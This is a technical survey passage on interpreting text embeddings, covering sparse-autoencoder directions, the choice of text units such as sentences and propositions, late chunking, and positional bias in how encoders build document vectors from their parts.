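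The researchers tested 20 labels on new texts from each of three datasets. Of the 60 labels, 45 were significant predictors, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. One dataset came from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers one of two headlines for the same article. Headlines that mentioned being surprised, shocked or unprepared got the most clicks in their pair 16 percentage points more often than other headlines did. Headlines that included a question to the reader did so 12 points less often. For speeches in the US Congress, an older study had found that the phrase "oil companies" was a sign of a Democratic speaker. HypotheSAEs produced the more informative label "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

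These results describe a whole dataset. They don't show that a separately trained head relies on surprise when it scores a particular headline. For that, the analyst would have to write the head's own score in terms of the dictionary:

w·z ≈ w·b + c₁(w·d₁) + … + c_M(w·d_M)

Each term is then the contribution of one named direction, and the terms add up to the score minus the contribution of the part of z that the dictionary does not reproduce.

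### How stable the directions are

Names for directions are of little use if every new dictionary produces different ones. Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values learn partly different directions, and broad directions often split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues argue that there could still be a fixed set of underlying features, with larger dictionaries recovering more of them, starting with the most common.

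They tested the idea on 90 million texts with two encoders, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 46 degrees. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction dictionary had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal components, the overlap was usually zero and never above 15%. Chance matches are very unlikely in thousands of dimensions, but matched directions can still differ in meaning.

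The size of the dictionary also affects how precisely its directions can be named. One direction in the smaller Gemini dictionary activated for mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate directions for these. However, between 41% and 74% of directions had no counterpart in a dictionary trained on different texts, so an explanation that relies on a single direction should be checked against a second dictionary.

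### Decomposing the tokens before pooling

A dictionary of document vectors starts from a vector in which pooling has already merged the tokens. Tehenan and colleagues apply the dictionary one step earlier, which links named directions to positions in the text. They write the final vector of token t as a sparse combination of directions, which they call atoms:

hₜ ≈ Σₖ cₜₖ dₖ

With mean pooling, the average moves inside the sum. For a sentence of T tokens the pooled vector is

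z ≈ Σₖ c̄ₖ dₖ, with c̄ₖ = (c₁ₖ + … + c_Tₖ) / T

so the average of the tokens' codes is a code for the whole sentence. The argument needs mean pooling and would fail for an encoder that keeps only the last token.

The data were 20,000 sentences, or more than 140,000 tokens, from the Brown corpus of American English. The three encoders were all-MiniLM-L6-v2, all-mpnet-base-v2 and multilingual-e5-large. The researchers first trained probes to predict grammatical properties from the token vectors. On MiniLM, a linear probe identified the part of speech with 0.89 accuracy and a non-linear probe with 0.94. The gaps were similarly small for the other two encoders. Non-linear probes did modestly better on dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Probes on shuffled data performed near chance. A token's position in the sentence was hard to recover.

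They then learned the atoms with a loss that rewards both reconstructing the token vectors and predicting the grammatical labels. In the best MiniLM dictionary, which had only 64 atoms, 92% of one atom's activity fell on adjectives that modify a noun, such as "technical" and "major". Another atom was active mainly on numbers. Because the loss rewarded predicting grammatical labels, finding grammatical atoms does not show that the encoder itself organises its space by grammar. Across all the MiniLM settings, the codes' best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 for parts of speech but only 0.44 for dependency labels.

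To measure what survives pooling, Tehenan and colleagues give each atom the contribution

aₖ = c̄ₖ (dₖ·z)

which is large if the sentence uses the atom a lot and the atom points in the same direction as the sentence vector. Summed over all atoms, the contributions equal the squared length of z, up to reconstruction error. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most. Their number may explain part of this, but punctuation is common too and contributed little.

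The average c̄ₖ does not show how an atom's activity is distributed across tokens. In a ten-token sentence, an atom that is active at 0.2 on every token has an average of 0.2, and so does an atom that is active at 2.0 on one token and inactive on the other nine. The first might reflect a formal style throughout, and the second a single dosage. To tell them apart, an analyst has to go back to the token codes, for example by computing their variance, as Tehenan and colleagues did.

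The token codes can also be used to attribute the score to sentences and atoms, though the paper does not do this. With a linear head, token t contributes cₜₖ(w·dₖ)/T to the score through atom k. Adding these terms over the tokens of a sentence gives the sentence a score, and adding them over the whole text gives the atom a score. However, each term is assigned to a token's position after attention, and the information at that position may have come from words elsewhere in the text.

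### Does predicting a property show that the vector encodes it?

Question-based vectors and probes both rely on predicting a property from an embedding. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) argue that successful prediction does not show that the embedding contains the property. They examined a common test in which a model uses a word's vector to predict what people say about the word, for instance that a raven is a bird. The vectors came from the input layer of BERT. Two of the three datasets, McRae and Buchanan, list features for each word. The third, Binder, contains people's ratings of words on 65 scales such as brightness, and the researchers used the 62 scales that had no missing values.

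The controls replace the real features with meaningless ones or change the input. The first two columns give the F1 score for the ten highest-ranked features, and the last gives a rank correlation.

| What the model predicts | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real features, from the features themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Random features, same number per word | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
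| Random numbers throughout | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Difference in length between word and feature name | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

On the first two datasets, BERT's vectors score almost as well as the answers themselves, so the low scores are mostly due to the method's limits. On the third dataset, a nonsensical quantity is about as predictable as human ratings. In another control, Herasimchyk and colleagues gave every McRae word random categories, so that a raven might be a fruit or a building, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the test detects whether similar words have similar features, but cannot establish which features the vectors contain.

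The controls show that a raw score means little without a matched baseline. Real features still did much better than random ones on all three datasets, so the controls do not show that the properties are absent. The study also covers only single words at BERT's input, so its numbers do not apply to document vectors. Tehenan and colleagues' probes scored near chance on shuffled data, which makes their scores on real data somewhat more credible. CQG-MBQA's 96% agreement with a language model's answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because most answers are meant to be "no" and a network that always predicted "no" could also score well.

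### Which passage activated the direction

A direction in a document vector has one activation for the whole document. If the direction labelled "reports a randomised trial" is active for a 40-page patent, the activation does not show whether the patent mentions a trial in its summary, in a description of earlier work or nowhere. A reader can check a headline at a glance, but for a long document the analyst needs a second method that treats the activation as the score and attributes it to units of the text.

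Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Dense Retrieval as Mixture of Topics*, did this for a search encoder whose vectors they had divided into up to 48 sub-vectors. They used integrated gradients, which traces an output back to the input, to find the words that most influenced each sub-vector, and then masked all but the top 5% of words. The error in reproducing a sub-vector was 1.26 when they kept its own top words, 1.45 when they kept the top words for the whole vector, and 1.80 when they kept random words. Different parts of a passage thus mattered for different sub-vectors, and a single set of highlights would have hidden those differences.

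Autoencoders trained on tokens make the link easier to see. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that shows the classifier's predicted probabilities beside the snippets that activate a direction. In a news classifier, for example, one direction activates on sports statistics.

A highlighted passage shows where the evidence is, but not which of its properties matters. If a method highlights "Vaccinated patients died half as often", the sentence might count because it mentions vaccines, reports deaths, compares two groups or gives a number. A named direction can separate these possibilities, and it can also connect texts that share no words. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders are most useful for discovering such patterns when nobody knows in advance what to look for. For example,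 Nick and Lily, in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, compared the outputs of several language models and found that Grok 4 took more care than the others to state its assumptions. This pattern was spread over thousands of answers, so highlighting a passage in any one of them would not have revealed it.

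## Words, phrases, sentences, propositions and sections as units

Before an analyst can score the parts of a document, a program has to split it. It can do so at several levels, and each split loses something. Take this invented passage from a research summary:

> Results in mice
>
> The drug shrank most tumours. It did not cause the liver damage that ended an earlier trial.

The heading restricts both sentences to mice, "It" refers to the drug, and "not" reverses the claim about liver damage.

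### How programs find units

The smallest unit is the token. A tokeniser cuts text into strings from a fixed vocabulary, so a common word is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "tumours" may be two. A program recovers words by joining the tokens between spaces or punctuation marks.

Phrases come from a parser, a program that analyses grammar. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, with the main verb at the top. Any word plus everything below it forms a phrase. In the second sentence, "damage" depends on "cause" and "ended" depends on "damage". The phrases include "an earlier trial", "that ended an earlier trial" and "the liver damage that ended an earlier trial", each inside the next. The word "not" depends on the main verb, "cause", so the smallest phrase containing both "not" and "damage" is the whole sentence.

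Most sentence splitters rely on punctuation to find the boundaries between sentences, according to *Segment Any Text* (2024), which presents a trained splitter that works in 85 languages even without punctuation or capital letters. Headings often cause errors because they have no full stop. If a file loses its line breaks, a splitter can treat "Results in mice The drug shrank most tumours" as one sentence.

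Discourse units, usually clauses, are the smallest pieces of text that can be linked by relations such as cause or contrast. Ogrodniczuk, Latusek and colleagues (2025), in *Where Frameworks (Dis)agree*, find them by applying five rules to a dependency tree. The rules pick out the head word of each clause, and a unit is that word plus everything below it in the tree, except what belongs to another head. In "Mary, who likes to sing, lost her voice", the heads are "lost" and "likes", so the unit "who likes to sing" interrupts the unit "Mary lost her voice".

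On five English datasets, the rules averaged an F1 of 0.90, compared with about 0.95 for models trained on each dataset separately. The datasets mostly agree on clauses but differ on details, such as whether a second verb with the same subject starts a new unit. The best systems in a 2025 competition across 16 languages averaged 0.92 when given sentence boundaries and parses, and 0.87 on plain text, as Braud, Zeldes and colleagues (2025) report in *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection*.

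A proposition is a single fact that the text conveys, and researchers represent it in two ways. *PropSegmEnt* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022) represents it as a subset of the words in a sentence. The words need not be adjacent, and two propositions can share words. *Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to rewrite the text as short statements that each make sense alone and cannot be split further. GPT-4 rewrote 42,000 Wikipedia passages this way, and a smaller model trained on the results rewrote the rest of Wikipedia. In a manual check of 445 of the smaller model's propositions, 1.3% were not fully supported by the passage, 2.0% could be split further and 3.1% did not make sense alone.

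A section is a heading plus the text up to the next heading of the same level. Programs can read headings from a web page's markup tags, but on a scanned page they have to infer them from the layout. If a text has no headings, many splitters cut it at a fixed length or where neighbouring sentences have dissimilar vectors. In *Breaking It Down*, Allamraju, Chitale and colleagues (2025) trained models on 93 million sentence pairs from biomedical articles to predict whether two sentences belong to the same section. Their splitters start a new chunk wherever the predicted probability falls below 0.5.

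The table applies these definitions to the passage. For phrases, it uses the largest ones below each main verb.

| Unit | Result | Keeps | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Results / in / mice / The / drug / … | exact position | "not" is apart from "cause", and "liver" from "damage" |
| Phrase | … / It / did / not / cause / the liver damage that ended an earlier trial | "liver damage" as one thing | "not" is still on its own |
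| Discourse unit | … / It did not cause the liver damage / that ended an earlier trial | the negation with its claim | "that" has lost its noun |
| Sentence | Results in mice / The drug shrank… / It did not cause… | the negation and the link to the earlier trial | "It" has lost its referent, and the restriction to mice is gone |
| Proposition, as marked words | The drug shrank most tumours / It did not cause the liver damage / liver damage ended an earlier trial | one fact per unit | as for sentences |
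| Proposition, rewritten | The drug shrank most tumours in mice / The drug did not cause liver damage in mice / Liver damage ended an earlier trial | negation, referent and mice | the original wording |
| Section | the whole passage | everything | one score covers all the claims |

### The case for units

The most obvious advantage of units over coordinates is that people can read them. Readers can also check units against the source. For example, if a sentence about liver damage gets a high score, a reader can find it in the document and judge whether its meaning matches what the explanation implies.

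Propositions rewritten by a language model need an extra check, because the model may have changed the meaning. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, tested a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It was 92.8% accurate at deciding whether a proposition belonged to a given sentence. Some of its errors involved statements that were true in context. For example, it accepted "Timothée Chalamet is an actor" for a sentence that began "He began his acting career".

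Units also make it possible to compare documents in detail. PropSegmEnt paired news articles about the same event and Wikipedia pages about the same subject. For 46% of sentences, the other document supported at least some of the content, but for 74% of those it supported only part. For example, one sentence states that the Andy Warhol Museum in Warhol's hometown, Pittsburgh, has a large permanent collection. The other document confirms that Pittsburgh is his hometown but doesn't mention the museum. Comparing propositions would find this match, which comparing whole sentences would miss.

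### Small units and large units

Small units locate a contribution precisely but lose context. For example, a high score on the word "not" doesn't show which claim it negates. Scoring whole sections preserves the context, but the reader may have to search through forty sentences to find what mattered. One compromise is to score sections first and split only the important ones.

Search experiments suggest that long units also dilute the information they contain. *Dense X Retrieval* indexed Wikipedia as passages averaging 58.5 words, sentences averaging 21.0 and propositions averaging 11.2. It then measured how often the answer to a question appeared in the top five passages, with each passage ranked by its best unit. For SimCSE, an encoder trained on single sentences, the rate was 34% with whole passages, 41% with sentences and 46% with propositions. For two encoders trained on pairs of questions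 and passages, propositions beat passages by less than three percentage points. The best size therefore seems to depend partly on the texts an encoder was trained on. The propositions were also easier to understand alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from shortness.

Some properties, such as genre, exist only in units larger than a word. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, studied whether a language model's internal vectors reflect a passage's genre. They had Mistral-7B write texts from 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then divided the texts into 3,914 chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. The researchers fed each chunk back into Mistral-7B, averaged its activations in a given layer and trained simple classifiers on the averages.

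The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.98, but this is a generous estimate because code and speech are easy to tell apart and Mistral-7B had written the texts itself. On CORE, a collection of real web texts with eight broader and more similar categories, such as opinion and personal blog, the best score was 0.71. Classifiers did worse on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, so the scores depend on what the model learned in training. The results suggest that an analyst could group paragraphs by genre and test whether, for example, instructional ones tend to raise a prediction.

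### Units that depend on their context

Embedded on its own, "He denied it" gets the same vector whether it comes from a report on a bribery trial or an interview with a footballer, so the vector can reflect a denial but not who denied what. Sentences that depend on context in this way are common. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) found in *Decontextualization* that only about 30% of sampled Wikipedia sentences could stand alone as written. Around 60% needed edits, and around 10% could not be fixed with small edits. The problem is probably worse in other genres, because a pilot study found news and literary text harder to rewrite.

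One remedy is to rewrite the unit. Choi and colleagues call a rewrite valid if a reader can interpret it without context and it is true under the same conditions as the original sentence in its context. Typical edits replace a pronoun with a name, remove a "therefore" or add a qualifier such as "in the FIFA World Cup". The sentence from the passage could become "In mice, the drug did not cause the liver damage that ended an earlier trial." A sentence often has more than one valid rewrite. Here, an editor might add that the earlier trial tested the same drug, which the passage does not state.

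Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, show why additions of this kind cause problems. In one of their examples, "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018," which also claims that the album is a compilation. If a fact-checker cannot confirm that, it rejects the whole sentence, even though the date is right. Gunjal and Durrett estimate that rewriting causes such problems for an average of 6% of claims. They propose adding only what the reader needs to identify what the claim is about. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) takes a related approach, giving the rewriting model a sentence's ambiguous discourse units together with the units that clarify them.

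Adding context to a unit also makes its attribution score harder to interpret. If "In mice, the drug did not cause the liver damage" gets a high score, the cause may be "in mice", which comes from the heading. Contextual Retrieval, a method from the AI company Anthropic, puts a short explanation in front of each chunk before encoding it. This reduced the rate of failed searches by 35% in Anthropic's tests, according to *CRAwLeR* (2026), but any score for the chunk then includes the effect of the added text.

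### Encoding first and splitting afterwards

Late chunking leaves the text unchanged. Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *Late Chunking*, represent each unit u by its contextual vector:

e_u = (1/|u|) Σₜ hₜ, summed over the |u| tokens t in u

where hₜ is the final vector of token t after the encoder has processed the whole document. The method still needs a splitter to set the boundaries, but it requires no extra training.

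Günther and colleagues compared the query "Berlin" with sentences from a Wikipedia article about the city. One sentence gives the city's population and refers to Berlin only with pronouns. Its similarity to the query rose from 0.71 when the sentence was encoded alone to 0.82 with late chunking. The similarity of another sentence, which refers to Berlin only as "the city", rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the same score as the sentence that names Berlin.

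In a second example, they asked about the revenue growth of a fictional company, ACME. The score of the relevant sentence, "It highlighted a 3% revenue growth over the previous quarter", rose from 0.63 to 0.85, which moved it to first place. Three of the other four sentences also became much more similar to the query, and the one that names ACME became only slightly less similar. Scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.85 for the five isolated vectors and from 0.80 to 0.85 for the five contextual vectors. Such small differences can be enough for a search engine, which only needs the right order, but they are less useful for an explanation because they barely separate the sentence that reports the growth from its neighbours.

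Late chunking improved the average score across three encoders and four search datasets by 1.5 to 1.9 points out of 100, depending on the splitter. It did not help when the relevant text was a short insertion in an unrelated document, because the surrounding text added only noise.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, measured this kind of interference by joining three to six random Wikipedia articles into one document, in varying orders, and comparing each article's contextual vector with its isolated vector. The first article kept most of its original content, while later ones drifted further from theirs. The effect was weaker in English and Chinese than in German, Italian, Korean or Hindi. This drift is a distortion because randomly chosen articles don't provide useful context for one another, such as what a pronoun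 refers to. In a real document, useful context and distortion would be mixed together.

Schuhmacher and colleagues note that late chunking needs an encoder with meaningful token vectors. Models trained with mean pooling have them, but encoders that use only the first or last token may not. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) points out that the method also requires access to the token vectors, so an analyst cannot use it with an online service that returns only the document vector.

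### How many propositions does a sentence have?

How to split a text into units is partly a choice, most clearly with propositions. According to the PropSegmEnt guidelines, there is no single correct way to split a sentence. Annotators should mark only what the author presents as fact and choose the simplest propositions possible, but they can decide details such as whether to include articles. The researchers counted two propositions as the same if at least 80% of the words that appeared in either one appeared in both. Even with this tolerance, agreement between annotators reached an F1 of only 0.57.

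In Li and colleagues' analysis of the Wikipedia part of the data, the average sentence has 4.18 propositions. Annotators' counts for the same sentence correlated at 0.735 and differed by 2.03 on average. Counts from automatic methods also vary. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9.

Differences in how annotators split a sentence into propositions can change an explanation. Suppose a sentence contributes 0.9 to a logit, spread evenly over its propositions. Each proposition gets 0.45 if one annotator splits the sentence into two, but 0.18 if another splits it into five. A proposition from elsewhere with a score of 0.3 would rank below the first annotator's propositions and above the second's, although the model and the document are the same. An analysis is therefore worth repeating with a second splitter.

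Li and colleagues also tested whether the number of propositions in a sentence can be predicted before anyone splits it. Longer sentences have more propositions, so a token count alone predicts the number well. To find out whether a method captures anything besides length, they controlled for length statistically. They also took pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, and checked how often each method correctly identified the one with more propositions.

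| Predictor | Correlation with human count | Same, with length held constant | Equal-length pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.81 | −0.04 | not applicable |
| CPIDR, a counter based on parts of speech | 0.66 | −0.18 | 42% |
| Count of verbs and event nouns | 0.57 | −0.06 | 48% |
| Linear probe on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Linear probe on Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 0.77 | 0.40 | 67% |
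| Linear probe on Qwen3 Embedding 4B | 0.79 | 0.46 | 71% |

After controlling for length, the rule-based counters do no better than chance. The probes, which predict the count from the sentence's embedding, still correlate moderately with the annotators' counts, and the small encoder from 2021 does about as well as the much larger one from 2025. Sentence embeddings thus contain some information about how many facts a sentence conveys, at least as these annotators counted them.

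The probes predict only the number of propositions in a sentence, not where to split it. They are also least reliable on long sentences, which can be split in the most ways. On the longest tenth of sentences, with 48 to 98 tokens, they underestimated the count by 1.5 to 2.3 propositions on average.

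## How far a document vector is the sum of its units

Much unit-level analysis assumes that a document's vector is close to a weighted sum of the isolated vectors of its units:

z ≈ α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₙeₙ

Here eᵢ is the vector that the encoder gives unit i on its own, and αᵢ is a weight. If this holds, a linear head's score splits in the same way:

b + w·z ≈ b + α₁(w·e₁) + … + αₙ(w·eₙ)

Each term is then its unit's attribution. Suppose that the three sentences of an abstract have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their values of w·eᵢ are 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. The sentences contribute 1.0, 0.3 and −0.2, so the abstract's logit should be about 1.1 plus the constant.

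Some document vectors satisfy the equation by construction. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) defines a document's vector as the plain mean of its sentence vectors. In the model of text that Freyaldenhoven analyses, every word has a fixed vector, so the vectors of a document's parts always average to the document's vector. The next section covers prediction models designed to be additive.

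An encoder that processes the whole document at once offers no such guarantee. With mean pooling, the document vector is exactly a weighted average, but of the contextual vectors cᵢ:

z = (t₁/T)c₁ + (t₂/T)c₂ + … + (tₙ/T)cₙ

where unit i has tᵢ of the document's T tokens. (This ignores special tokens and any processing after pooling.) The assumption about isolated vectors therefore requires that attention changes the units' vectors only a little, or in ways that cancel out. With first-token or last-token pooling, even the exact version is missing.

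### Rebuilding a document vector from its sentences

Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tested the assumption on biomedical abstracts, Paul Graham's essays, Amazon reviews, argumentative texts and Reddit posts. They used eight encoders to compute a vector for each text and, separately, for each of its sentences, and scaled all vectors to length one. For each text, they then regressed the document vector on the sentence vectors using ordinary least squares. Each coordinate is one data point in this regression, so a ten-sentence text with a 768-number vector gives 768 data points and ten weights to estimate.

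Across the encoders and collections, R² ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.876. On average, the best weighted sum of a text's sentence vectors therefore reproduced about 88% of the squared length of its document vector, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.94 between the two.

However, the regression fitted new weights for every document and measured R² on the same coordinates it used to fit them. The result shows that good weights exist, but not that they can be found without the document vector. Overfitting alone can't explain the high values, because ten random directions in 768 dimensions would reproduce only about 1.3% of the squared length on average, and a hundred about 13%.

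A more serious problem is that vectors from the same encoder often point in similar directions whatever the texts are about. When Li and colleagues compared sentences with propositions, the raw cosines were around 0.7 whether or not the proposition belonged to the sentence. Suppose every vector is the sum of a part shared by all texts and an individual part at right angles to it, and that two unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.7. The shared part then makes up 70% of each squared length. A weighted sum of many unrelated sentences could reproduce nearly all of the shared part, because the sentences' individual parts would average out. The sum would reach an R² of about 0.7 without containing anything specific to the document.

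Against that baseline, an R² of 0.876 would mean that a document's own sentences reproduce about 59% of its individual part. If unrelated texts had a cosine of only 0.2, the figure would be about 85%. Lee and colleagues did not fit document vectors with sentences from other documents, so their result doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

Their removal test also suggests that the sentence vectors overlap a good deal. When the middle half of a text's sentences was deleted, the median cosine between the new vector and the original was 0.95. If the sentences had contributed equally long vectors at right angles, the cosine would have dropped to √0.5, about 0.71. The test doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from the shared part and how much from the sentences being on the same topic.

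### The extra weight of early sentences

Lee and colleagues used the regression weights as measures of importance. If a two-sentence text had weights of 0.8 and 0.6, they counted the first sentence as a third more important than the second. The weights generally fell from the start of a text to the end.

Since writers often put their main point first, the researchers repeated the regressions on texts with the sentences in random order. The first sentence still tended to get a higher weight, so this habit cannot fully explain the effect.

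The strength of the effect depended on how the encoder represents word order. Absolute encodings add a position vector to each token's vector. Rotary encodings rotate the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position. ALiBi reduces attention between distant tokens. In the shuffled texts, the correlation between a sentence's position and its weight was −0.13 for absolute encodings, −0.12 for rotary ones and −0.08 for ALiBi.

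These correlations are weak, with position accounting for less than 2% of the variation in the weights. They ranged from −0.12 to −0.20 in texts of 5 to 15 sentences and were not statistically distinguishable from zero in texts of more than 45 sentences. Position could still have an effect in long texts, because extra weight on the first sentence alone would hardly change a correlation over fifty positions.

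Inserting meaningless placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum") produced larger differences. The table shows the cosine between the old and new document vectors when the placeholder made up 20% of the new text.

| Position encoding | Inserted at the beginning | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Deleting sentences had a similar effect. The median cosine similarity was 10.6% lower after removing the first half of a text than after removing the last half.

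Truncation may exaggerate these differences. Three of the encoders accept at most 512 tokens, and Lee and colleagues cut the ends off longer texts. If they did so after inserting the placeholder, a placeholder at the end of a long essay would have been cut, while one at the beginning would have pushed real sentences past the limit. Both ALiBi encoders accept at least 1,024 tokens, which might explain part of their apparent robustness.

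Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, traced the effect to a stage of training. They divided 24,000 web documents into ten equal parts, embedded each part on its own, and compared its vector with the document vector. When their encoder had been trained only to fill in missing words, the ten similarities were about equal. After they trained it to match random excerpts from the same document, similarity fell from the first part to the last. The same decline appeared with average pooling and with the encoder's usual method.

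The excerpts were equally likely to come from any part of a document, so the matching task itself did not favour beginnings. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the encoder adapted to web pages whose early paragraphs better represent the whole. Further training on MS MARCO, where the relevant passage often comes early, strengthened the effect. Lee and colleagues instead propose that the effect arises because developers cut long training texts from the end, so encoders are trained more on early positions.

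More recent encoders show the same pattern. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compares the vector of each full text with the vectors of its beginning, middle and end, each embedded separately. The table gives the average cosines for 10,000 educational web texts with a mean length of 339 words.

| Encoder | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-m3 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| stella_en_400M_v5 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
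| text-embedding-3-large | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

On 10,000 shorter passages, all six encoders gave the highest similarity for the beginning, a lower one for the middle and the lowest for the end. The texts kept their original order, so part of the gap may come from openings that summarise what follows.

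A lower similarity also doesn't mean that information is missing from the vector. The same researchers wrote questions about the beginning, middle or end of longer texts and measured how well each encoder found the right text. NV-Embed-v2 scored 87.4, 88.4 and 88.1 out of 100, so it did no worse on the later parts, although its similarities favour the beginning. But bge-m3's score fell from 88.6 to 80.4.

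### Position and language in long documents

Schuhmacher and colleagues, who joined Wikipedia articles into longer documents (see the discussion of late chunking), also measured how well a document's vector represents each article in it. Each article was 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, and they joined every set in all possible orders, so a set of six gave 720 documents. Differences between positions therefore could not come from the articles' content.

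They tested two encoders, mGTE with first-token pooling and jina-v3 with mean pooling. For documents made up of three articles, the table shows the average cosine between the document vector and the vector of each article embedded on its own.

| Encoder and language | First article | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| jina-v3, English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
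| jina-v3, German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

In German, mGTE's document vector was almost the same as the first article's vector, even though that article made up only about a third of the text. The effect was weaker in longer documents. With six German articles, the first article's vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the document vector and the fifth's had 0.61, and the difference was not statistically significant.

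Language also mattered in mixed-language documents. With mGTE, a German article followed by two English ones gave cosines of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.66, while an English article followed by two German ones gave 0.83, 0.57 and 0.54. With jina-v3, a Korean article followed by four English ones had a cosine of 0.43, while the first English article had 0.53. Weights αᵢ based on length alone would not capture either effect.

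In documents of three English articles, the cosine between jina-v3's isolated and contextual vectors was 0.92 for the first article, 0.67 for the second and 0.72 for the third. In German, the cosines were 0.94, 0.53 and 0.56. Because jina-v3 uses mean pooling, the error in a sum of isolated vectors comes from the differences between the isolated and contextual vectors. The vectors of sentences that contain pronouns or continue an argument may change more in context than those of these self-contained articles.

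The researchers then looked for the cause in mGTE's attention. Its document vector is the final vector of a special token at the start of the text, so they divided the text into blocks of 128 tokens and added up the attention that this token gave to each block. The first block received the most. Their correction gives every block the same total:

a′ⱼ = aⱼ · m / A_B

where aⱼ is the start token's original attention to token j, A_B is the total for the block that contains j, and m is the same for every block. Within a block, tokens keep their relative shares. The correction applies to the last six of twelve layers and needs a second pass through the encoder but no training.

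In documents of three German articles, it changed the cosines from 0.94, 0.43 and 0.43 to 0.68, 0.60 and 0.59. For English documents, the cosines became nearly equal, at 0.70, 0.72 and 0.70. For a German article followed by two English ones, they became 0.62, 0.73 and 0.71. The original emphasis on the first position had partly hidden the encoder's preference for English.

Schuhmacher and colleagues tested the correction only on mGTE, and did not test it on search or classification. The correction also changes the document vector, so an analyst cannot use it to explain an existing prediction, which the head made from the uncorrected vector. A more even representation does not make the vector additive either, because the corrected encoder still mixes tokens through attention.

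### Tests with propositions, words and concepts

The strongest apparent evidence against the assumption comes from a small test by Li and colleagues. They took 48 sentences that language models had split into propositions, and found the weighted sum of proposition vectors closest to each sentence vector. The part of the sentence vector that this sum could not reproduce was 0.94 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.9999 for Qwen3 Embedding, where 1 would mean that the propositions reproduced nothing. They conclude that a sentence embedding is not a linear combination of its propositions' embeddings.

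These numbers are hard to reconcile with the raw cosines of about 0.7 in the same study. A single proposition with a cosine of 0.7 reproduces 49% of a sentence vector's squared length, which leaves a remainder of at most 0.71. A possible explanation is whitening, a linear transformation that removes the correlations between coordinates and gives them all the same variance. Fitting it to a few dozen vectors with hundreds of coordinates each makes the vectors of different texts nearly perpendicular. Because of this problem, Li and colleagues retracted the regression results of their pilot study, which used the same number of sentences. If the projections also used whitened vectors, the remainders mostly reflect the whitening. The test is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats it on a larger sample of unwhitened vectors.

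Tests on two-word compounds show why such measurements need a baseline. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) took 8,956 compounds such as "bookstore" and computed the cosine between each compound's vector and the sum of the vectors of its two words. As a baseline, they also computed the cosines between random pairs of compounds. The last column shows how far the two sets of cosines differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones.

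| Encoder | Mean cosine between sum and compound | Separation from random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.29 |

BERT has the highest cosine but the worst separation, because its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar. OpenAI's encoder has the lowest cosine but separates the two groups about as well as Google's and Mistral's. Ranking the encoders by cosine alone would therefore be misleading. The researchers also report a comparison of invented compounds, such as "zoodough", with real ones for Mistral's vectors, and simple addition worked about as well for both. However, a compound is a much easier case than a document because it has only two parts.

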